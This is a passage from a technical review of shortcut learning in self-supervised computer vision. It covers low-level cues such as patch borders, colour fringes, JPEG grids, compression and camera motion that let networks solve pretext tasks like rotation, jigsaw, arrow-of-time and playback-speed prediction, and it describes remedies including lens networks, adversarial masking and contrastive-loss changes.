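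Average accuracy was lower when apertures covered all three patches (75.49%) than when they covered two (76.25%). If the benefit came mainly from hiding borders, a third aperture should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. The result fits the stated purpose better, because an uncovered patch still lets the later layers learn from a complete view.

In linear evaluation on ImageNet, the aperture improved the fourth and fifth convolutional layers of AlexNet but made the first three worse. Mundhenk and colleagues expected this kind of shift if the aperture favours the middle layers. But the early layers could also be weaker because the network matches borders less, if matching borders does help to form simple features. A designer who plans to use the early layers, for example to analyse texture, has reason to leave the aperture out.

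### Borders in later tasks

Researchers have carried these precautions over to newer designs, usually without testing them separately. In *PatchRot*, Chhabra, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and processes them as a sequence, to predict the angle by which each patch had been rotated. They left random gaps of up to half a patch width between patches to keep the network from finding the angle by matching a patch's lines to those of its neighbours. They also avoided padding the images, because the padded pixels would have shown which way a patch had been turned.

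In this task, the gaps between patches reduced each training image from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, leaving only 56% of the pixels. Chhabra and colleagues found that using the smaller images worked better than enlarging the patches again. On CIFAR-10, linear evaluation accuracy was 75.8% with the smaller images and 73.9% with enlarged patches.

Puzzles have also returned as extra training for language models that accept images. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, trained such a model to put image tiles, video clips and points at different depths in order, and reported better perception of fine detail and spatial relations. They trimmed 5% from each end of every video clip so that the model could not match the frames at the cuts. But they cut photographs into nine tiles with no gaps between them, so the model could still match the borders.

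It is unclear how much such a model gains from those borders. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to train a language model on image puzzles struggled even with four tiles, although matching four borders would be enough to solve them. A cue that a small convolutional network finds easily may be hard for a model that receives each tile through a separate image encoder and has to answer in words.

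*Learning to Perceive "Where"* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) revives relative position as an addition to current training methods. The network receives two views of one photograph and estimates how far apart they are and how their sizes compare. The program resizes both views to the same dimensions, so their scales usually differ, and alters their colours independently. It also rejects pairs with a large overlap, because the network could solve those by matching a detail that appears in both.

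Shen and colleagues did not test these precautions separately, but the whole task improved the representation. Adding it to MAE, a method that trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, raised linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet from 44.6% to 52.6%. Accuracy on a nine-tile jigsaw test rose from 77.95% to 98.58%, which they interpret as better spatial reasoning. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, because Noroozi and Favaro's network also solved 98% of its puzzles when it could match the borders.

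## Resampling, compression and watermark cues in other pretext tasks

In the patch puzzles, the cues were already in the photograph before the program cut it up. Other pretext tasks alter the image or video, by shrinking it, rotating it or dropping frames, and each change can leave a trace in the pixels. A network that detects the trace can solve the task without using the content.

### Counting

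In *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro trained a network to count without telling it what to count. The program cuts an image into four quarters, or tiles, and also shrinks the whole image to half its width and height, so all five pictures have the same size. The network converts each picture into a vector φ of 1,000 numbers, none of them negative, and training pushes it towards

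φ(shrunken image) = φ(tile 1) + φ(tile 2) + φ(tile 3) + φ(tile 4).

If one of the numbers were a count of dogs' heads, for example, the counts for the four tiles would add up to the count for the whole image, unless a cut split a head. A network could also satisfy the rule by always outputting zero. The loss therefore has a second term, which penalises the network if the sum for one image's tiles is close to the vector for a different image.

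The researchers worried that the network might measure colours instead of counting. Suppose a photograph is 40% blue and its tiles are 80%, 60%, 20% and 0% blue. The tiles add up to 160%, four times too much. But if the network can distinguish tiles from shrunken images, it can divide each tile's percentage by four. The sum is then 20 + 15 + 5 + 0 = 40, and the rule holds. Different photographs usually have different colours, so this solution also satisfies the second term.

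A network can use two traces to distinguish a shrunken image from a tile. Shrinking replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages, while a tile keeps its original pixels. The colour fringes also differ. A shrunken image shows the whole photograph, so its fringes point along lines from the centre in every direction, while those in a tile run mostly along one diagonal.

To test whether the network had learned to recognise the shrinking, the researchers trained it with one resizing method and tested it with others. They measured error as the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, divided by the squared length of the shrunken image's vector. A network trained with the Lanczos method had an error of 0.19 on images shrunk the same way and 1.02 on images shrunk by linear interpolation, so in the second case the mismatch was about as large as the count. When each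 training step used one of four methods chosen at random, the error stayed between 0.29 and 0.37 for every method.

This test is inconclusive because linear interpolation blurs more than Lanczos, and a network that really counted small details would also find fewer of them in a blurrier image. Object detection results on VOC 2007 after fine-tuning are better evidence that the trace did harm.

| Resizing method | Training images | Detection (mAP) |
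|---|---|---|
| Random choice of four | 33% colour, 67% grey | 51.4 |
| Random choice of four | All grey | 50.4 |
| Random choice of four | All colour | 48.2 |
| Area | 33% colour, 67% grey | 49.2 |
| Cubic | 33% colour, 67% grey | 48.9 |
| Linear | 33% colour, 67% grey | 48.4 |
| Lanczos | 33% colour, 67% grey | 47.3 |

Choosing the resizing method at random improved detection by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Two rows of the table show roughly how much scores vary by chance. When an image shrinks to exactly half its size, the linear and area methods both average two-by-two blocks of pixels, so they should score nearly the same, yet they differ by 0.8 points. The gain from random resizing is well above that difference, but the 1.0-point loss from removing all colour is only slightly above it. That loss does agree with the evidence from birds and cars that networks benefit from seeing some colour.

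Training only on colour images gave a result 3.2 points lower than training on a mixture of colour and grey images. The researchers had already cropped each photograph to its central region, and they added grey images to weaken the fringes further. But grey images also make the colour-measuring solution less useful, so the fringes may account for only part of the 3.2 points. The program makes either all the pictures in a puzzle grey or none of them, because mixing them would create a new difference between tiles and shrunken images.

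Random resizing varies the trace that resizing leaves but doesn't remove the difference between the whole image and the tiles, because the program still resizes only the whole image. Enlarging each tile slightly and then shrinking it back would leave traces of resizing in both, though the tiles would lose some sharpness.

### Rotation

The rotation task avoids resampling by design. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) chose multiples of 90 degrees partly because a program can make these turns by flipping an image and swapping its rows with its columns, which moves the pixels without recalculating them. Changing the scale or aspect ratio would require resizing, which leaves easily detected traces. Because these rotations avoid resizing, Gidaris et al. considered special preprocessing unnecessary.

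Their argument covers traces left by rotating an image, but not cues already in the photograph, such as the lettering of a watermark or logo. Black bars are a weaker cue because they only narrow the four possible rotations to two. In a widescreen film frame they lie along the top and bottom, and a quarter turn moves them to the sides. Cropping removes the bars, but it may not remove a watermark, which can be anywhere in the picture.

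Gidaris and colleagues also tried eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Diagonal rotations require computing new pixel values and leave empty corners that would reveal the angle, so the researchers kept only a central square that excluded the corners. A classifier trained on the resulting features identified 88.51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.06% for four rotations. The researchers suggest that the diagonal rotations left visible artefacts or that eight angles were too hard to tell apart. The half-point difference is not enough to establish which explanation is right, or to rule out chance.

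After a 45-degree rotation, cropping away the empty corners loses half the picture, because the largest safe square has sides 71% as long as the original's. *H2RBox* (2022), a method for detecting objects at any angle, got better results by filling the corners with a mirror image of the picture, which keeps more of the picture. This would be risky in a task where the model must predict the angle, because the seams of the mirror image lie at the angle of rotation.

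#### The JPEG grid

Even after the empty corners of a rotated image are cropped out, traces of JPEG compression can reveal the angle. JPEG compresses a photograph in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid at their borders. If a program rotates the picture, the grid rotates too. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, studied networks that estimate rotations between 0 and 360 degrees. The networks were meant to straighten photographs rather than learn a representation, but a program generated their labels, as in a pretext task.

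An outside group, ORTUS AI, noticed that one of Woehrer's published models was sensitive to such processing and suspected that the grid was the cause. Woehrer then re-saved the rotated test pictures as JPEGs at quality 90, a barely visible change. One network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees. About three quarters of its predictions were now within 2 degrees of a multiple of 90, as expected if it was relying on the new, upright grid.

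Two further experiments confirmed this:

- Woehrer saved pictures of random noise as JPEGs, rotated them and gave them to the network. Noise has no right way up, and a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the test counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 degrees of the true angle or differed from it by quarter turns. Guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. The network scored 12.9% on noise with no grid, 42.1% on noise saved at quality 90 and 96.1% at quality 50.
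- Woehrer blurred real photographs to suppress their own grid and added a new one, turned 20 degrees away from the content. The two networks tested followed the grid on 97% of the images, but still chose the correct quadrant on about 90%. They used the content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle.

These results support the choice of quarter turns for the pretext task, because a network cannot use the grid to tell them apart. With eight rotations, however, it could use the grid to tell the diagonal turns from the others.

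Whether a network learned the cue depended on its output and the amount of training data. With about 83,000 training images, re-saving the test pictures raised the error by 4.5 to 20.3 degrees for networks that chose among 360 one-degree classes, but by only 0.2 to 1.2 degrees for networks that predicted the angle as a point on a circle or in a similar continuous code. According to Woehrer, narrow classes reward any cue that makes an answer more exact, while a continuous loss changes little once the answer is nearly right. With 1,474 training images, even the classifiers' error rose by no more than about 1 degree. The classifiers therefore relied on the cue more when they had more data, probably because the trace is so faint that a network needs many examples to learn it.

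The remedy is to re-save every training picture as a JPEG after rotating and cropping it, at a random quality between 40 and 90. This adds the same upright grid at every rotation angle. Woehrer also chose the interpolation method at random. The best network trained this way had an average error of 3.76 degrees on re-saved test pictures, compared with 6.09 for the best earlier model. The 2.84 degrees measured before re-saving is not a fair comparison, because the original JPEG grid supplied much of that precision.

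### Playing a video forwards or backwards

In the *arrow-of-time* task, a program plays some videos backwards and a network has to identify which ones. Solving it should require learning that water falls and that people usually walk forwards. Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, gave their network only the optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the picture moves from frame to frame. They investigated three cues unrelated to the events filmed.

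"Learning and Using the Arrow of Time" (Wei et al., 2018) trained a network to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards, and looked for low-level cues that gave away the answer. The first was black bars at the edges of the frame, which appeared in 46% of the videos in UCF101, a dataset of human actions. Compression had left the bars not quite black, and in one bar the pixel values changed over time in a pattern that looked different in reverse. Setting the bars to pure black lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 90%.

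The researchers found the second cue, camera movement, by taking the 1,000 videos that the network classified most confidently and grouping them by their representations. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. Film-makers evidently favour some movements over their reverse. On the videos that software could stabilise well, removing the camera's movement lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

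The third possible cue was H.264 video compression, which often stores a frame as changes from an earlier one and so might leave a trace of the video's original direction. To test this, the researchers collected 16,900 shots that had never been compressed this way. They made one copy compressed forwards and another compressed backwards, then trained and tested networks on every combination of the three versions. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 59.1% each time, so the compression gave the networks no usable cue.

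Minderer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that compression artefacts are a known shortcut. The black bars support that claim, but the direct test of H.264 showed no shortcut. That test used optical flow, so a network given pixels might still detect a trace of compression.

The researchers cleaned about 1.7 million Flickr videos by removing the bars and keeping only the clips that they could stabilise, which left 147,000. In a test on UCF101, pretraining on cleaned videos raised the network's action recognition accuracy after fine-tuning from 79.3% to 86.3%. But the comparison includes no network pretrained on uncleaned videos, so it does not show how much the cleaning helped.

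An extended version of the paper by Wei and colleagues adds a check with simulated billiards. When the simulation had no friction and the balls lost no energy in collisions, the motion was equally plausible in both directions, and the network's accuracy was 50%. Accuracy rose to 97% with friction and 95% with energy loss in collisions. If making or reversing the clips had left a trace in the optical flow, the network should have done better than chance on the clips without friction or energy loss.

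Biologists still use the task. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Cell Event Recognition through Time Arrow Prediction* (2024) applies it to microscope videos of living cells, and the learned features help to recognise events such as cell division. These videos are unlikely to contain black bars or zooms, but fluorescent dyes often fade under the microscope's light, so a designer would need to check that overall brightness does not reveal the direction of time.

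### Detecting playback speed

In *SpeedNet*, Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell whether a video was playing at normal speed or at double speed, which they produced by skipping frames. They did not expect perfect accuracy, because a clip in which nothing moves looks the same at both speeds. When the network was nearly perfect on new clips from Kinetics, the dataset it had trained on, they concluded that it was using artefacts of compression or frame skipping.

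SpeedNet, which trains a network to tell normal-speed video from sped-up video, uses three measures against shortcuts. It resizes each clip to a random size between 64 and 336 pixels, because the resulting blur hides small flickers that compression leaves in the pixels. It also skips frames at random in both classes, so that "normal" means 1 to 1.2 times the original speed and "fast" means 1.7 to 2.2 times. The third measure is to put the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same training batch.

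The network was tested on Kinetics and on 100 videos from the Need for Speed collection, filmed at 240 frames per second. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Measures used | Kinetics (%) | Need for Speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 57.4 |
| Random size | 90.0 | 57.7 |
| Random size and frame skipping | 88.2 | 59.3 |
| All three | 75.6 | 73.6 |

The fully protected network scored 73.6% on the second collection, so unfamiliar videos alone are unlikely to explain the unprotected network's low score there. The preparation of the second test probably explains much of the difference. The researchers kept every tenth frame for normal speed and every twentieth for double speed, so both classes had missing frames, whereas only the fast clips did in the Kinetics test.

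Most of the improvement on the second collection came from putting both versions in one batch, and it is not obvious why. A trace of skipped frames would still distinguish the two versions, but comparing them directly may have made differences in movement easier to learn. Gidaris and colleagues likewise obtained much better features when they trained on all four rotations of an image together.

To test the representation, Benaim and colleagues fine-tuned the network trained with every precaution to recognise actions. It reached 81.1% on UCF101, compared with 73.8% without pretraining. They measured the effect of each precaution only on the speed task, so it is unknown how much the shortcuts harmed the representation.

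### Looking for traces before training

When processing leaves traces in one class of images, applying it to every class is often easier than removing the traces. *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020) describes a classifier that has to recognise how an image was transformed. In one of the transformations, a second network fills in part of the picture, and the classifier could learn to spot that network's faint artefacts. Training the second network to fool the classifier was not enough to prevent this. The researchers therefore also replaced half of the unaltered images in each batch with versions in which the second network had reproduced a random patch, leaving similar artefacts, so that artefacts alone no longer identified the transformation.

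Traces can also come from the network's own design. In *Space-Time Correspondence as a Contrastive Random Walk* (2020), a network trained to match regions across video frames learned a shortcut when it processed each frame as a whole. The researchers suspected that it was using the image borders to work out positions, but the shortcut persisted when they removed the padding at the borders and when they restricted the network to areas the border could not affect. Blurring random frames to hide compression traces also failed. The network even made some progress on videos of pure noise, which contain nothing to recognise.

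A designer should therefore list every operation that differs between the classes, including cropping, padding, resizing and saving, and work out what trace each one leaves. If the task is to detect whether a photograph has been enlarged, the list would include interpolation, the wider spacing of the JPEG grid and the crop that restores the original size. The program can then apply the same operations to every class, or vary them at random where that is impossible. The designer should separately check the source material for cues such as watermarks and camera movements, which may change with the answer but have nothing to do with the content the network should learn. Running the finished program on noise is a simple test for remaining traces, since any accuracy above chance must come from something other than content.

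## Training a second network to find and remove shortcuts

Preset processing steps protect a pretext task only from traces that the designer has thought of. Minderer and colleagues automated the search for shortcuts. They assumed that the features a network first uses to solve a pretext task are also the easiest for a second network to learn to spoil. This second network, the *lens network*, changes each training image slightly to make the task harder.

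### How the two networks train against each other

The *feature network*, a ResNet-50, computes the representation. The lens network is a *U-Net*, which shrinks an image in stages to a coarse map and then enlarges it, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging stages. The lens network's output is added to the original image, so if all its weights are zero, the image is unchanged. It has 3.87 million parameters, compared with 23.51 million in the feature network.

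Each training step goes as follows:

1. The lens network turns an image *x* into an altered image *x*′.
2. The feature network tries to solve the pretext task on both *x* and *x*′, and adjusts its weights to lower the pretext loss.
3. The lens network adjusts its own weights to raise the pretext loss on *x*′, but pays a penalty for every pixel it changes.

The lens network minimises

adversarial loss + λ‖*x* − *x*′‖²,

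where ‖*x* − *x*′‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and λ sets their price. Without this penalty, it could make the task impossible by blanking out the picture.

Minderer and colleagues considered two adversarial losses. The *full* loss is the pretext loss with its sign reversed, and it can be used with any pretext task. The *least likely* loss, which applies only to classification tasks, trains the lens network to raise the probability of whichever answer the feature network currently gives the lowest probability.

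The full loss gives the lens network little signal on the images where a shortcut is most useful, because cross-entropy is almost flat once the feature network assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer. The least likely loss still gives a strong signal on these images, because its slope with respect to the score it is meant to raise is close to 1 in magnitude.

The penalty squares each change, so it is lower for faint or small alterations. In one colour channel of a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing 400 fringe pixels by 20 levels gives a penalty of 160,000 before multiplying by λ. Erasing a 40 by 10 pixel watermark by changing each pixel by 100 levels gives 4 million. Shifting the whole channel by only 10 levels gives a larger penalty, about 5 million.

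After pretraining, Minderer and colleagues passed each image through the feature network twice, once altered and once unaltered, and joined the two vectors. They argue that removing shortcuts this way never reduces the information in the representation, because the unaltered copy still contains the removed features. But the same network produces both vectors and learned from both kinds of images, so it could still miss something that a network trained only on unaltered images would have learned.

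### Planted cues

The researchers tested whether the lens network could remove a known shortcut by adding the network to the CIFAR-10 rotation experiment with the planted arrow, described earlier. They also tested a second planted cue, a shift between the colour channels that revealed the direction throughout the image.

The arrow had reduced linear evaluation accuracy from 81.8% to 17.8%, and the lens network restored it to 76.8%. The colour shift had reduced it to 19.3%, and the lens network restored it to 73.5%. The lens network recovered about 92% of the loss from the arrow and 87% of the loss from the colour shift. Its output images also showed that it had removed the cues.

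A planted cue is an easy target because every training image contains it and it always gives the right answer. Real fringes vary in strength, disappear in smooth patches and sometimes point the wrong way. They also don't reveal how a photograph has been rotated, so the planted colour shift looks like a fringe but carries different information. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how much of a faint and unreliable cue it would remove.

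### Results on ImageNet

Minderer and colleagues then pretrained networks on ImageNet with four tasks: rotation, relative position, jigsaw and the *exemplar task*, in which a network learns to give altered copies of one image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. They trained every network with its task's usual hand-made remedies, so any gain from the lens network was in addition to the effect of those remedies.

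They also compared the lens network with the *fast gradient sign method*, a standard form of one-step adversarial training. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It doesn't train a second network, so it cannot learn about shortcuts that many images share.

The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. For the first three columns of scores, the classifier received a double-length vector, which was the joined vector for the lens network and two copies of the same vector for the other networks. For the last two columns, the classifier received a single vector, which for the lens network came from the altered image.

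| Pretext task | Baseline, double | One-step, double | Lens network, double | Baseline, single | Lens network, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| Relative position | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 38.2 |

The lens network improved results on every task, with or without joined features. On relative position, one-step training did almost as well, so most of the gain may come from making the task harder with small pixel changes, whatever produces them. The lens network had a clearer advantage on the exemplar and jigsaw tasks.

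Copying the baseline's features adds no information, yet it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, probably because it changed how the linear classifier trained. Joining the altered and unaltered features helped the lens network by about the same amount on three of the four pretext tasks. On rotation, it helped clearly more than copying did, by about 0.9 points. These results give little reason to think that the unaltered images added much useful information for ImageNet classification, although they might for another downstream task.

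On Places205, the lens network raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points with double vectors, while one-step training lowered it on the exemplar and jigsaw tasks. Vector length mattered here too. For rotation, the baseline scored 41.3% with a single vector and the lens network scored 41.8%, both higher than the 40.6% that the lens network reached with joined features. Comparisons of such methods should therefore keep the vector length the same and test more than one length.

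### What the lens network changes

Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives a *difference image*, which shows where the lens network made its changes. These differed between the tasks:

- In relative position, the most prominent changes were to colour fringes at high-contrast edges.
- In the jigsaw task, the lens network made diffuse colour changes towards the borders, which suggests that networks match colours across neighbouring patches. It also changed edges in brightness.
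- In the rotation task, it concealed text and watermarks, but also the heads and feet of animals.
- In the exemplar task, it changed the colour of the whole picture, which suggests that networks match copies by their average colour.

The usual preprocessing for relative position turns two thirds of the patches grey, but some of the fringe cue evidently survived in the rest. Chroma blurring affects only colour, and the jigsaw images suggest that blurring brightness as well could help.

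Varying λ gives a rough ranking of features. In one series of rotation images, the lens network already altered an animal's eyes and nose at λ = 2,560, but its legs only when λ was as low as 320. The ranking depends on both how useful a feature is and how little the image must change to alter it. A very useful cue spread over the whole image might therefore be altered only at low λ.

The lens network can raise the loss by adding misleading cues as well as by erasing existing ones, so a change in a difference image may show either. In *Feature Dropout*, a similar network drew letter-like marks on top of letters that the researchers had planted in photographs. A designer can therefore use difference images to find candidate cues, but still needs to test each one by altering it directly.

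Minderer and colleagues found that the two patch tasks tended to require large changes to the same images, while rotation and exemplar tended to require large changes to different images. They suggest that training on rotation and exemplar together might work well, since the two tasks seem to have different shortcuts, but they did not test this.

### Replacing hand-made remedies

If the lens network removes shortcuts by itself, some of the hand-made remedies should become unnecessary. Minderer and colleagues tested this by leaving them out. The lens network made up for the missing colour dropping (here, random conversion to grey) in every task that used it, and did better without colour dropping on the exemplar task.

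For relative position, the researchers also left out the other remedies. The lens network could partly replace random jitter, but not colour standardisation, which gives each patch the same average colour and contrast. They attribute this failure to the squared penalty, which is large when the lens changes the colour of a whole patch. A designer who uses a lens network should therefore keep standardisation, which removes the colour cue with almost no downside.

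The lens network could be most useful for uncurated images. Minderer and colleagues trained rotation networks on a million frames from YouTube videos, which often contain credits, channel logos and black bars. These networks were less accurate on ImageNet than those pretrained on ImageNet itself, and adding the lens network recovered about half of the difference. On Places205, the network trained on video frames with a lens did about as well as the ImageNet baseline.

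They then compared lens networks trained on the two datasets, looking for images that one altered much more than the other. The six images that the ImageNet version altered most relative to the video version all showed dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. The video version mainly altered images with strong horizontal and vertical edges, possibly because of black bars, and was more sensitive to text. The researchers see this as a way of counteracting a dataset's biases, but an overrepresented feature may still be useful. A later task of naming dog breeds, for example, would need what the ImageNet version removed.

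### When the usual score does not improve

Minderer and colleagues also tried the lens network on SimCLR, a form of *contrastive learning*, which pulls together the representations of altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet was 68.9% without the lens network and lower with it at every value of λ they tried. With the lens network, accuracy rose steadily as λ increased and the network changed the images less.

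This may be because the lens network mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail in the altered images, and SimCLR's own random alterations already include colour changes and blurring. When the researchers left colour changes and blurring out of SimCLR, the lens network improved accuracy, but not beyond that of the full version.

Other measurements did improve. When tested on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, SimCLR classified 28.86% by shape on its own and more than 40% with the lens network. The lens network also raised the average score from 48.79 to 51.51 after fine-tuning on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a collection of 19 varied tasks.

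The improvement in the average came mostly from the benchmark's structured tasks, where the score rose from 33.82 to 40.17. On ordinary photographs, it fell from 51.08 to 49.96. Minderer and colleagues call the experiment an informal case study and do not report how much the benchmark scores varied between runs. Still, the results suggest that linear evaluation on ImageNet can hide the benefit of removing shortcuts, because texture alone is enough to recognise many of its classes.

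### The difficulty of choosing λ

The right λ depends on the size of the pretext loss, the dataset and the other alterations. For each task, the researchers found a suitable range, trained networks with five values of λ and reported the one with the best accuracy on the later task. Picking the best of five favours the lens network slightly, but results varied too little between repeated runs on ImageNet for this to explain gains of 2 to 4 points.

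The more serious problem is practical. Choosing λ this way takes several pretraining runs and a labelled task to compare them on, although self-supervision is meant to do without labels. A value chosen on ImageNet might also remove features that a different task needs. With SimCLR, for example, linear evaluation on ImageNet would have led a designer to discard a lens network that helped on other tasks.

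Training also takes more computation, because the feature network processes both versions of each image. In the exemplar task, there was not enough memory to process both, so the network trained only on altered images, though its joined representation also included features from unaltered ones.

### Hiding the traces of artificial damage

Jenni and Favaro (2018) had earlier used a second network for a narrower purpose. In *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, they trained a classifier to tell intact images from damaged ones, and wanted it to notice, for example, that an animal's leg was missing rather than that a patch of texture looked odd.

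To damage an image, they first used an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compress an image into a grid of features and then reconstruct it. Each entry in the grid describes an area of 18 by 18 pixels, and they deleted about half of the entries at random. A *repair network* then filled in the gaps. It was trained to make the classifier classify the result as an intact image. It could alter only the deleted entries, so it learned to produce plausible texture but could not restore whole objects.

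The classifier's convolutional features reached 79.94% accuracy on STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the repair network, accuracy was only 54.74%, as the classifier could easily detect the damage from local texture without learning much about objects.

Even with the repair network, one shortcut remained. The damaged images had passed through the autoencoder, which might leave faint patterns in the pixels, so Jenni and Favaro passed the intact images through it too. When they used the original photographs instead, accuracy fell to 74.99%, so both classes still needed to be processed in the same way.

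The repair network is part of one particular pretext task and removes cues that the designer's procedure has created. A lens network can also remove cues that were already in the photographs, and it works with almost any pretext task. Minderer and colleagues describe their lens method as a generalisation of the repair method.

### Later versions of the lens network

Several later methods replace the squared penalty. *Viewmaker Networks* (Tamkin, Wu and Goodman, 2020) gives a similar network a fixed budget for the sum of absolute pixel changes, and random noise as an extra input so that it alters the same image differently each time. In contrastive training on CIFAR-10, the learned changes gave a linear evaluation accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 52.01% for random noise with the same budget and 86.2% for SimCLR's hand-made alterations. Adding the learned changes to the full hand-made set did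 not improve accuracy on clean images.

The randomness may reduce the risk of losing useful features. *Feature Dropout* tested the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 photographs with digits printed over them. The network hid the digit in some copies and left it readable in others. The resulting representation was 69.3% accurate on the objects and 94.3% on the digits, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for the hand-made alterations. With letters instead of digits, it did better than the hand-made alterations on the letters but slightly worse on the objects (71.9% against 74.8%).

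Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens network to training with labels. One part of their version selects the pixels to replace, and another produces the replacements. The penalty depends on the area replaced, so it is no higher for removing a bright logo than a faint one of the same size, and small areas carry no penalty. When they gave CIFAR-10 images a dot whose colour revealed the class, accuracy on clean images fell from 75.1% to 28.5%, and their method restored it to 70.5%.

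The method was less effective against a text watermark that covered the whole picture. In telling geese from pelicans, where guessing would score about 50%, the watermark reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 52.4%, and the method raised it only to 61.0%. The best size for the free area was also close to the size of the planted cue, and a designer would not know the size of a real cue in advance.

Müller and colleagues noticed that training could cycle. Once the lens network had removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it, so training no longer pushed the lens network to remove it and the cue returned. Giving the classifier an unaltered copy of each image as well reduced the problem. Minderer and colleagues had also trained on both versions, but they did so to keep the feature network suited to ordinary images.

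Another approach is to hide parts of the image instead of altering them. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a U-Net to choose masks that make it hard to match a masked image with the original. A penalty keeps the U-Net from masking everything or nothing. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a version of the method that needs less computation raised the accuracy of BYOL, a related training method that doesn't compare different images, from 74.3% to 80.8%, but lowered SimCLR's from 77.5% to 76.1%. Shi and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the method on the full ImageNet.

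### Removing cues from the representation

A network can also train against changes to its representation of images, without a second network to edit pixels. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a change that reduces the similarity between two copies of one image by a fixed amount and increases the similarity between different images. The features the network already relies on are then no longer enough, so it has to find others. The method adds almost no computation to training.

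Across eight tests, training only on the changed similarities averaged 76.0% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training (75.9%). Using both losses together did better than either alone. Robinson and colleagues prefer their approach partly because changes to pixels mainly affect low-level features, but those are the features that a designer worried about colour fringes wants to remove.

If the designer already knows the cue and has labels for it, *gradient reversal* is a more direct method. A small classifier learns to predict the cue from the representation, while the main network adjusts its weights to make that prediction fail. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares a version of this method with other ways to remove a known confounding factor from medical images. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that should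 follow instructions but can guess the task from what they see. Constantly changing how the network represented the visual cue was enough to make the robot rely on the instruction, without hiding the cue completely.

The lens network was originally meant to find unknown cues, which gradient reversal cannot do. Some researchers have recently looked for training objectives that an easy cue alone cannot satisfy, so that no cue has to be found or removed. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network on two copies of an image so that its representation of one copy contains all the information that copy has about the other. A representation that records only a watermark fails this condition, because the copy also contains information about the object.

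They tested it by placing a different random patch in the corner of every STL-10 image. SimCLR's accuracy fell from about 70% to 10%, no better than guessing. The new method scored 52.2% with the patches and 49.8% without them, so the patches didn't hurt its accuracy, but it was about 20 points worse than SimCLR on clean images.

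## Colour and competing features in contrastive learning

SimCLR is trained to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Adding a random patch to the corner of every photograph severely reduced its accuracy, because both copies contained the patch and SimCLR could use it to match them. SimCLR can use colour in a similar way in ordinary photographs, since two crops of one photograph usually have much the same colours.

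### The contrastive loss

The program makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch, and the network turns every copy into a vector. For each copy, the network then has to pick out its partner from all the other copies in the batch. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, uses this loss for a copy *i* whose partner is *j*:

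loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)/τ) ]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over every copy in the batch except *i*. The lower the *temperature* τ, the more a difference in similarity counts. The formula is the same cross-entropy, −log *p*, as in the patch puzzles, with the partner as the right answer.

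For example, a batch of 256 photographs gives 512 copies, so each copy has one partner and 510 wrong candidates. If all the similarities are equal, *p* is 1/511 and the loss is 6.2. When τ is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0 for all the others, *p* rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.06. The slope of the loss is then −0.06, so the network has little left to learn from this copy. The loss is the same whether the two copies are similar because they show the same dog or because they have the same watermark.

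Wang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image its own watermark. SimCLR's loss then fell quickly to zero, much faster than on images without watermarks. An unusually fast fall in the loss is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut.

### Matching photographs by their colours

A colour histogram records how many pixels have each level of intensity. SimCLR's developers plotted histograms for several crops of two photographs and found that they could tell from these alone which photograph a crop came from. They conjectured that networks use this shortcut when cropping is the only alteration. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR* gives the matching histograms of crops from the same image as a reason for combining several alterations.

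A rough calculation shows that colour could be enough to match two crops of the same photograph. SimCLR's standard batch has 4,096 photographs. If a network measures a crop's average red, green and blue on a scale of 16 levels each, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible results, one for each photograph in the batch. Photographs are not spread evenly over these results, and two crops of the same photograph rarely have exactly the same average, but a full colour histogram contains far more information than three averages.

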